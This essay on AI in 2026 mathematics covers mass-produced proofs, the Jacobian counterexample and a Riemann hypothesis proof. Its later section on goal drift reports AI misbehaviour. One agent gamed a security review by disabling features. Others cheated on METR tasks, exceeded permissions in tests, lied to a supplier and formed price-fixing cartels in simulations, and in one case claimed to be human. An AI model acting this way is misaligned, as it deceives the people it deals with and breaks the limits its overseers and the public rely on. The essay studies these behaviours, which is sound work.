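On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the papers cover about 9 percent of them. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) says that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Nobody can have steered most of these proofs step by step, so the model presumably chose the steps itself.

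The model did not choose the problems. Many are named after mathematicians who worked on them long ago, such as Hadwiger, Kaplansky and Mahler. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the release covers 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models. Those AI models judged importance, but only among questions that people had already asked. The release shows which problems the model could solve, but not which it would have chosen.

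OpenAI described 63 percent of the problems as fully solved and reported special cases for another 27 percent. About 42 percent came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Lean confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether that statement matches the question mathematicians were asking. Four days after the release, when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had checked this match for the whole collection. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) later reported that a checking system running on GPT-6 Astra had found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it examined.

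Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, looked at 38 of the most prominent problems to see what was new in the proofs. The model had often applied an established method where no one seems to have used it before. For example, it applied a 2009 theorem about simple circuits to a question about whether nearby whole numbers tend to have an even or an odd number of prime factors.

Other proofs, like Hilbert's work on invariants, show that something exists without constructing it. One proves that a computer can multiply two n × n tables of numbers in roughly n^(9/4) steps, but it doesn't provide a method for doing so. (In November, OpenAI proved that no method can do better than this exponent.)

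One of the papers concerns whether any algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, if the equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians expected the answer to be no, but they couldn't find the kind of definition of the whole numbers in terms of fractions that their argument required. The model's proof doesn't use such a definition. The paper had no Lean version in October and relied on two other new papers in the release, so it is less secure than the computer-checked results. If the proof holds up, the step everyone had been working on was unnecessary.

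Xie found no new foundational theory in the 38 proofs. These assessments are provisional because an AI system did the first reading of each proof, and "new" means only that a limited search found no precedent.

### A strip without zeros

The most striking result in the release concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s. The places where it equals zero determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter have a real part between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis states that it is always exactly 1/2. Before October, mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a sliver of this strip that keeps getting narrower. OpenAI's model proved that there are none with a real part above 7/8. The zeros are symmetric about 1/2, so there are none below 1/8 either.

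As a result, the number of primes below x differs from the standard prediction by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10²⁴, that bound is about 10²¹, whereas the Riemann hypothesis would give about 10¹².

The 199-page proof relies heavily on earlier work. It studies sums of the Möbius function μ(n), which is 1 if n is a product of an even number of different primes, −1 if the number is odd, and 0 if some prime divides n more than once. The more these terms cancel, the fewer places the zeros can be. According to Xie, the proof attaches extra factors to the terms, which turns the sums into cubic Gauss sums, which number theorists already knew well. The known symmetries of those sums then move the problem from a sparse family to another, for which earlier work had established strong cancellation on average. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper describes its contribution as making two existing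 methods of comparison compatible, though it also proves a new sieve, a tool for sifting whole numbers by their prime factors.

So the model had human precedent for most of the parts, but not for the idea of combining these two methods. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving a result this strong without also proving the whole Riemann hypothesis. The computer-checked proof shows that the idea was right. It is less clear how independently the model arrived at it, because OpenAI says this result did not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take that to mean the model used far more computing, but it could also have had more help from people.

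### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture, posed in 1939, concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another map of the same kind undoes the first.

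In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a map that breaks this rule. Hammersley (2026), in *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, recounts that Alpöge announced it during the football World Cup final, and that mathematicians had confirmed it within a day. With u = 1 + xy, the map sends x, y and z to

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
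- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map has Jacobian determinant −2 everywhere, but it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse.

Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), notes that the example is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Three formulas of this degree in three variables have up to 360 coefficients. Even if each had to be a whole number from −12 to 12, the range this example needs, a brute-force search would have about 10⁵⁰³ maps to try. Something must have guided the search to a tiny part of that space.

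Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. They had also expected Erdős's unit distance conjecture to be true, but an OpenAI model disproved it in May using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine, no one had successfully applied those ideas to the problem before. If these models had just absorbed what experts expect, they should have kept looking for proofs, unless somebody told them to look for counterexamples. Evidently, a system can borrow people's sense of relevance without being bound by their beliefs.

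### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, worked out with Claude. It superseded the October result for the zeta function less than seven weeks later, though the October theorem also covers a wider family of functions. The announcement is four pages long, but Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, cites Alpöge's estimate that a readable version of the 17-million-line Lean proof would take more than 250,000 pages.

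No person can have chosen most of those steps. Pagel explains that AI systems of this kind start with an overall plan, divide the problem into smaller statements and attempt a proof of each. Some agents supervise others, compare their progress and abandon dead ends. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were bad at deciding what to abandon. They dropped their most ambitious ideas after a few weak experiments. This decision may be easier in mathematics, because a failed proof attempt often shows exactly where the gap is.

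Pagel writes that the human mathematician frames the question and steers, and that Alpöge describes repeated attempts with Claude. The proof therefore doesn't show what Claude would have done alone.

It is also hard to judge how well the steps were chosen. Lean requires details that a mathematician would skip, which accounts for some of the length. But a proof can also be long because it includes results that a better judge of relevance would have left out. Nobody has read the whole proof, so nobody knows how much shorter it could be.

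### Who picked out the enzyme?

In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. The new system's function was still unknown in early October. The discovery didn't start from a famous open question. DNA databases contain a vast number of unexplained sequences, so it depended on a person or an agent deciding that this one was worth a closer look.

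CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) describes a dispute about who was behind the discovery. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested. The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them.

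If Mestre is right about the guidance, people made the most important judgment. If the agents made it, they had a strong precedent, because CRISPR is so famous that anything resembling it looks promising. Records of what the agents flagged before anyone at Anthropic commented could show who picked out the system, but whether it was a good choice depends on what the enzymes turn out to do.

### Systems that look for their own questions

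In February, Anthropic (2026) described a pattern in AI-assisted physics, in which people identify the problem and models simplify and generalise. Much of the later work fits this pattern. For example, the physicist Nathaniel Craig wanted to define the Standard Model, the theory of the known elementary particles, on a grid of points. In OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, Craig describes how GPT-6 Astra helped turn the idea into a detailed proof.

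The system in *Bolzano* (2026) goes further by extracting open problems from research papers and attempting them without a person steering each one. Over four experiments it found a few hundred solutions, which its developers sent to the researchers who had posed the problems. Some of those researchers plan to include the solutions in revised versions of their papers, which suggests the problems were worth solving. But these experts had already recommended the problems by including them in their papers.

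Sometimes people's choice of problem is hidden in the data. The mathematician Yang-Hui He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, recalls feeding descriptions of Calabi–Yau manifolds, a type of curved space, into a simple neural network in 2017. The network soon predicted one of their properties with more than 90 percent accuracy, though it had no built-in knowledge of geometry. It relied on examples that mathematicians and physicists had been compiling since the 1980s, partly because string theory uses these spaces to describe hidden dimensions.

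*Hostages* (2026), an essay about the future of the mathematical profession, suggests that AI systems can't yet formulate essentially new problems but probably will eventually.

OpenAI may have been planning a test of something close to this. On 23 October, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quoted a mid-October essay. The essay predicted that OpenAI would claim early signs of "research taste" for its internal model Bel, which Leech and colleagues credit with the zero-free strip. Bel would start with one problem in a mathematician's area, then find and exhaust all the related problems in that person's research programme. This is a second-hand report of a plan, and OpenAI does not appear to have published any outcome by early December.

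Even a success would be hard to interpret. Whoever chose the first problem would have made the most important choice, and familiar moves, such as trying another dimension or dropping an assumption, often lead from there to the related problems. Taste is also largely about deciding which problems to leave alone. A model that solved all 200 problems related to a theorem would be extraordinarily capable, but a mathematician with good taste might have worked on only four of them. OpenAI could test taste more directly by limiting Bel to five problems and having the mathematician rank all 200 without knowing which ones Bel had picked.

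### What each view can claim

People chose the problem in nearly every one of these cases. Defenders of the stakes view would expect this, but it is weak evidence for their view because hardly anyone let a system choose. A company that wants to show what its model can do has good reason to give it famous problems.

The results on steps are harder for them to explain. Roli and colleagues denied that mathematical insight is algorithmic, and it is hard to believe that anyone could prove the Riemann hypothesis without insight. Jaeger's position is safer because he expected programs to outdo people at very long proofs, which he considers hard but well defined. But if proving the Riemann hypothesis is well defined in his sense, well-defined problems can require almost all the judgment mathematicians use after choosing a question. The view would then apply mainly to the choice of questions.

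The familiar-parts view fits the record best. The zero-free strip came from two existing methods, and Xie repeatedly found old theorems applied in new places. This support is somewhat weak, though, because a reader can describe almost any proof as a combination of known ideas. A new foundational theory would be a better test of the view, and Xie found none among the 38 proofs. So far, the record doesn't show whether AI systems can transform a field in Boden's sense or only combine and explore.

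The evidence that feedback can replace human examples is mixed. Reliable checking helps explain why AI advanced so fast in mathematics, while biologists still had to work out what the new enzymes do. But these systems, like AlphaProof, started from human text, and nobody has yet built a mathematical counterpart of AlphaGo Zero that reaches similar results from axioms alone.

If Braverman is right that people decide what matters, the large number of new proofs leaves them with more to decide. OpenAI seemed to accept this on 26 October, when it announced further results in mathematics, computer science and physics. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "raw research data", and OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. Those experts can still decide that a proof is unimportant. But if laboratories start using AI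 rankings of open problems to choose their targets, AI will have helped select which proofs the experts see.

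## Lost priorities in long autonomous tasks: missing stakes or missing ability

An AI system can take good steps towards solving a good problem and still lose track of the problem. The electrolyte agent has to pursue one aim for a month while its notes and results accumulate, and language-model agents have often failed at much shorter tasks. On the stakes view, they fail because the aim never mattered to them, but they may instead lack some ability.

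### How agents lose the thread

Goal drift occurs when an agent gradually departs from its assigned goal during a long task. The electrolyte agent might lose track of its search for a better battery and start ranking solvents by price. It might spend a week on a faulty voltmeter or test the same compound repeatedly. It might also pursue a high score at the expense of the score's purpose, for example by testing only cells that are sure to pass.

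Real agents have made similar mistakes. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine business. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lasted about 18 simulated days. It treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so its attempts to stock the machine failed. It then searched for emergency contacts, sent a notice that the business was closing, and complained of "unauthorized fees" when the charges continued. The same model managed the business well in its best run. It had nothing at stake in either run, so a lack of stakes can't explain the difference.

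Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind the simulation, also had Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's office. *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a second Claude agent that acted as chief executive and was supposed to keep the shopkeeper disciplined. Staff sometimes woke to find that the two agents had been chatting all night, congratulating each other in increasingly grand messages about "eternal transcendence".

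Willison (2026) describes a software team that asked GPT-6 Astra to apply the fixes from a security review. The model switched off all the insecure features, which satisfied the review but left the team without a working product.

### Why length makes a task harder

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When the text of a task exceeds this limit, the software around the model has to drop old text or replace it with a summary, and summaries lose details. Suppose the electrolyte agent notes that a cell failed because of a bad seal. The first summary might record only that the cell failed, and the next might list its solvent among those that don't work. If each summary has a 95 percent chance of keeping a given detail, that detail has about a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of surviving 20 summaries. To write a good summary, the agent has to judge what will matter later.

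A model may also imitate its own mistakes, because it has learned to continue whatever pattern it finds in a text. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models the plan and knowledge they needed for a long task, so they only had to carry out the plan. The models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were in the text they were given. Larger models were no less prone to this, but letting a model reason before answering reduced the problem.

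Even rare mistakes add up. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. For 100 steps, this gives

- 99 percent reliability per step: 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent
- 99.9 percent reliability per step: 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90 percent

An improvement of less than one percentage point per step more than doubles the chance of success. It also increases the length of the longest task the agent can finish half the time from about 69 steps to about 693.

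This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them. If one mistake makes the next more likely, some runs go badly wrong while others contain no mistakes. An agent that is 99 percent reliable but catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes does as well as one that is 99.9 percent reliable. But an agent that has misunderstood its aim may fail to notice its mistakes because it checks its work against the wrong aim.

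### Tests of goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift in a simulated investment firm. An agent manages the firm's portfolio and has a single goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Emails and news articles then push it towards making a profit, though none directly tells it to change its goal. The drift score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of the budget that the agent invests in companies that fit its goal. If the agent invests 80 percent of its budget in low-emission companies without the pressure and 60 percent with it, its score is 0.2.

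The researchers tested four models from 2024. When the prompt only stated the goal, the models' scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 if the goal was low emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 if it was profit. Drift almost disappeared when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal". Some of the drift may therefore have come from a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, since a human manager who received such emails from investors might also change course.

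In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit. In 240 runs with up to 64 such rounds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never invested in the wrong companies after the switch. At worst, it was slightly slow to sell shares it already held.

Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking rounds with filler text of the same length, most models drifted much less, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they replaced only the agent's replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents were copying patterns from their own record. The researchers call the evidence suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically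 significant.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, none released after 2025. GPT-4o mini still drifted under pressure, but the newer models showed practically no drift over 30 rounds. But some drifted when they took over from GPT-4o mini and could see its record. For example, Qwen3-235B continued in the wrong direction, while a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering generally identified the right goal but struggled to get back to it. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across these tests.

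These results are hard to attribute to stakes, because the models had equally little to lose, yet their drift ranged from severe to none. Even if a lack of stakes makes drift possible and ability determines how much of it occurs, improving ability might eliminate drift without giving the agent any stakes.

### Shops, simulated and real

The current version of the vending simulation covers a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. A model's score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000.

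Models are improving but remain far below that figure. In a talk also called *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) showed that the best Western models' balances rose by about $800 for each month later they were released, counting only models that made a profit. Claude Opus 4.7 led, ahead of the newer Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Petersson linked Opus 4.8's lower score to Anthropic's decision to drop a part of its training meant to develop business skills. In a later competition between three models, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

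A low balance doesn't prove that an agent lost its priorities, because the agent may have pursued profit all year but haggled badly. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark, likewise notes that final results show little about why agents succeed or fail.

The office shop provides more detail about the causes. Anthropic's first *Project Vend* report (2025) covers about a month in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop. The model lost money, sold tungsten cubes at a substantial loss because staff talked it into it, and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave the shopkeeper better records of customers and costs, and made it research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a loss became rare, though part of the improvement may have come from the customers, who had begun to tire of pressing for discounts.

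Shops that sell to the public have done less well. Andon Labs gave Claude models a store in San Francisco, and the models hired human staff. From March to late June 2026, the store took in $17,194 and spent $15,744 on running the models alone, before rent. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reported that the store was still losing money fast. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about $6,000 running a café in Stockholm, where it ordered too much and accepted a customer's claim to a 99 percent discount. GPT-5.5 took over and seemed to do somewhat better, but the publicity around the opening had passed by then, so the comparison isn't fair. New shops often lose money under human owners too.

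### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task an agent can complete. It times human experts on software tasks, has an agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the experts' times. METR (2026) gives the length of task that an agent completes with probability p as

t = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and β is 1, the agent has at least an 80 percent chance of success only on tasks of 2 hours or less. These figures measure task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

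In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that h had doubled about every seven months for six years, reaching about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By June 2026, METR (2026) put h at 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 40 hours. That figure counts the model's attempts at cheating as failures. If they count as successes, h is more than 270 hours. METR considers neither number robust. Few of METR's tasks are long enough to test such models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 take people 16 hours or more.

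METR's results also cast some doubt on the idea that agents fail mainly through random slips. GPT-5 had an h of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. METR normally makes six attempts at each task, so if every attempt had an even chance of success, GPT-5 would succeed in all six on only about 1 task in 64. It seems to have lacked something that particular tasks required. That fits missing ability better than indifference, since an indifferent agent would presumably be careless on all of them.

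The tasks are well specified, though, and a computer can score them. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the work as a whole. This somewhat supports the stakes view, because Jaeger expects programs to have more trouble with ill-defined problems. But an ill-defined task also demands more ability, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

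### Eighty-eight hours on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. The proof shows that a fluid starting at rest can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time under a smooth outside force. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Agents working on the problem exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of text.

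The aim couldn't easily drift because it was a precise mathematical statement. The official problem has four versions, two requiring a proof that the equations never break down and two requiring a proof that they can. OpenAI assigned the two kinds to separate groups. The aim survived even when OpenAI replaced the model with a further-trained version during the run, because the aim was in the prompts and not just in one agent's memory.

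People also steered the run. After nearly 100 agents solved a similar problem, for fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours, OpenAI's researchers decided Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the famous problems they were trying. They moved agents to it from the others and showed them the new result. Later they used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group, and put these into new prompts. After the agents found the proof, GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean and checking it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls the agents autonomous but describes them as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

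Using many groups can make up for the unreliability of each one. If each of 20 groups independently has a 10 percent chance of staying on course and finding a proof, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. This works in mathematics because a checker can recognise the successful group. OpenAI did not report how many agents went off course, so the run is weak evidence about the persistence of any one agent. It does show that a large system with nothing at stake can pursue a hard aim for days if the aim is precise and people help direct the work.

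### What each explanation predicts

Besides missing stakes and missing ability, a third possible cause is that training rewarded the wrong thing, so the agent keeps to an aim its users didn't intend. The table shows what should reduce lost priorities if each explanation is right.

| Main cause | Better models, memory and checking | Better rewards in training | Giving the agent something to lose |
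|---|---|---|---|
| Missing stakes | Little effect | Little effect | Large effect |
| Missing ability | Large effect | Some effect, if training teaches the skill | Little effect |
| Training that rewards the wrong thing | Little effect, or more skilful pursuit of the wrong aim | Large effect | Little effect |

Most of the evidence so far favours missing ability as the explanation. Newer models resisted pressure that made GPT-4o mini drift, and agents can now finish tasks many times longer than before. Reasoning before answering made models less likely to repeat their mistakes, and the office shop did better with newer models, better records and compulsory checks. Even the all-night conversations eventually proved fixable when Anthropic used firmer prompts. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the progress in practical work during 2025 came from the software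 around the models, which also suggests that the models lacked support more than a reason to care.

Defenders of the stakes view can answer that people supplied the priorities each time by writing the prompts and checklists, and that better tools only let human concern guide more of the task. That may be true, but it changes the prediction to say that somebody must care about the result, not necessarily the agent.

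Some failures fit the third explanation better. The shopkeeper that gave discounts still remembered that it was supposed to make a profit. Anthropic suspects that training to be helpful caused many of the shopkeeper's problems by leading it to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Arike and colleagues found that pressure worked best when it appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which are standard aims of training.

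More capable models can pursue a score too well. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing offer in the vending simulation and planned to make a rival depend on it for supplies. It also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. An agent that does this has kept track of its goal of making money but lost track of the limits any decent owner would take for granted. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tasks is similar.

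Changes in training may reduce this problem. OpenAI tested whether models would exceed their permissions when facing a difficult or impossible task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI did not isolate the cause of the improvement, and the problem is probably not solved, since Astra did switch off a team's features.

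Nobody has properly tested the last column of the table, either on long tasks or in the experiments with self-regulating networks. Anthropic did introduce the chief executive partly to put more pressure on the shopkeeper to perform. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic concluded that the pressure hadn't helped much. But sales targets from another copy of Claude are not real stakes, so this is only slight evidence against the stakes view.

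The agents in the open-ended research trials may have given up their most ambitious ideas early out of indifference, but training that rewards quick, finished answers could have had the same effect.

### People with a great deal at stake

People can lose track of their priorities even when their lives or careers depend on the result, so caring about the result does not seem to be enough to prevent this. As Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 approached Miami in 1972, the crew noticed that a landing-gear light had not come on. They became so absorbed in the bulb that nobody noticed the aircraft slowly losing height. It crashed in the Everglades and killed about a hundred people, including the pilots.

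Airlines responded by training crews to divide the work, so that one pilot always flies the aircraft while others deal with the fault. This remedy resembles Anthropic's compulsory checks. It works by organising pilots' attention rather than increasing their motivation, since they already cared about staying alive.

Stakes can even cause people to pursue a score instead of its purpose. Employees of the American bank Wells Fargo opened many accounts without customers' permission because they had to meet sales targets to keep their jobs. They understood that the targets were meant to measure how well the bank served its customers, but they had more to lose by missing a target than by serving customers badly.

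METR's human testers earned extra for speed or success, but some also gave up, submitted wrong answers or ran out of time after eight hours, according to a review on the blog emptysqua.re. METR calculates a task's length from successful attempts only, so an agent with a two-hour horizon is not being compared with people who always finish.

Still, people sometimes stick to a project for far longer than any agent has. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's last theorem for about seven years, then spent another year repairing a gap in the proof. Caring about the theorem surely helped him return to it after each failure. An agent can return to a problem because a program restarts it every morning, so persistence alone doesn't require stakes. But Wiles also had to judge, year after year, that the problem was still worth the effort, and the restart program doesn't make that judgment.

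### When the aim itself should change

Tests of drift assume that the assigned aim stays right, or that the instructions specify when to change it. In one experiment, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the prompt from profit to low emissions after 15 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models and the reasoning version of Claude switched immediately. Keeping an aim can therefore also be a failure, but in this experiment the researchers had already chosen the new one.

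The difficulty is clearer in another of their experiments, where an agent decides the order in which emergency room patients see a doctor and is assigned the goal of putting insured patients first. Critically ill patients have a 20 percent chance of dying in each round. Messages from the administration, and the deaths themselves, push the agent to put the sickest patients first instead. If it does, its drift score rises. Many people would say that this agent had found the right priority rather than lost it, but the score can't be used to tell the two apart.

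The researchers reasonably chose such a conflict to test whether agents follow instructions under pressure. Developers also have good reason to worry about agents that replace their instructions with their own aims. An agent that changes course whenever it receives a persuasive email is useless for running a shop and dangerous in a hospital. But if an agent never questions its aim, it will keep pursuing that aim even when it is mistaken.

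In the Navier–Stokes run, people decided when to change priorities. They could do so sensibly because the result on fluids without viscosity clearly showed progress towards a goal they already had. The film in the ruined cell shows no such progress, because judging its importance requires a new standard. The electrolyte agent would keep perfectly to its aim by throwing the film away. If it spent the fourth week on the film instead, a drift test would record a serious failure, and the company might agree.

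The same test would have counted against Robin Warren. His job was to diagnose stomach biopsies, and he spent two years collecting cases of bacteria that his colleagues thought unimportant. Better memory would help an agent keep track of both the battery and the film, and the agent could ask the company before dropping either. But none of the three explanations shows how the agent could tell, before anyone knows what the film is worth, whether it has become distracted or found a better aim.
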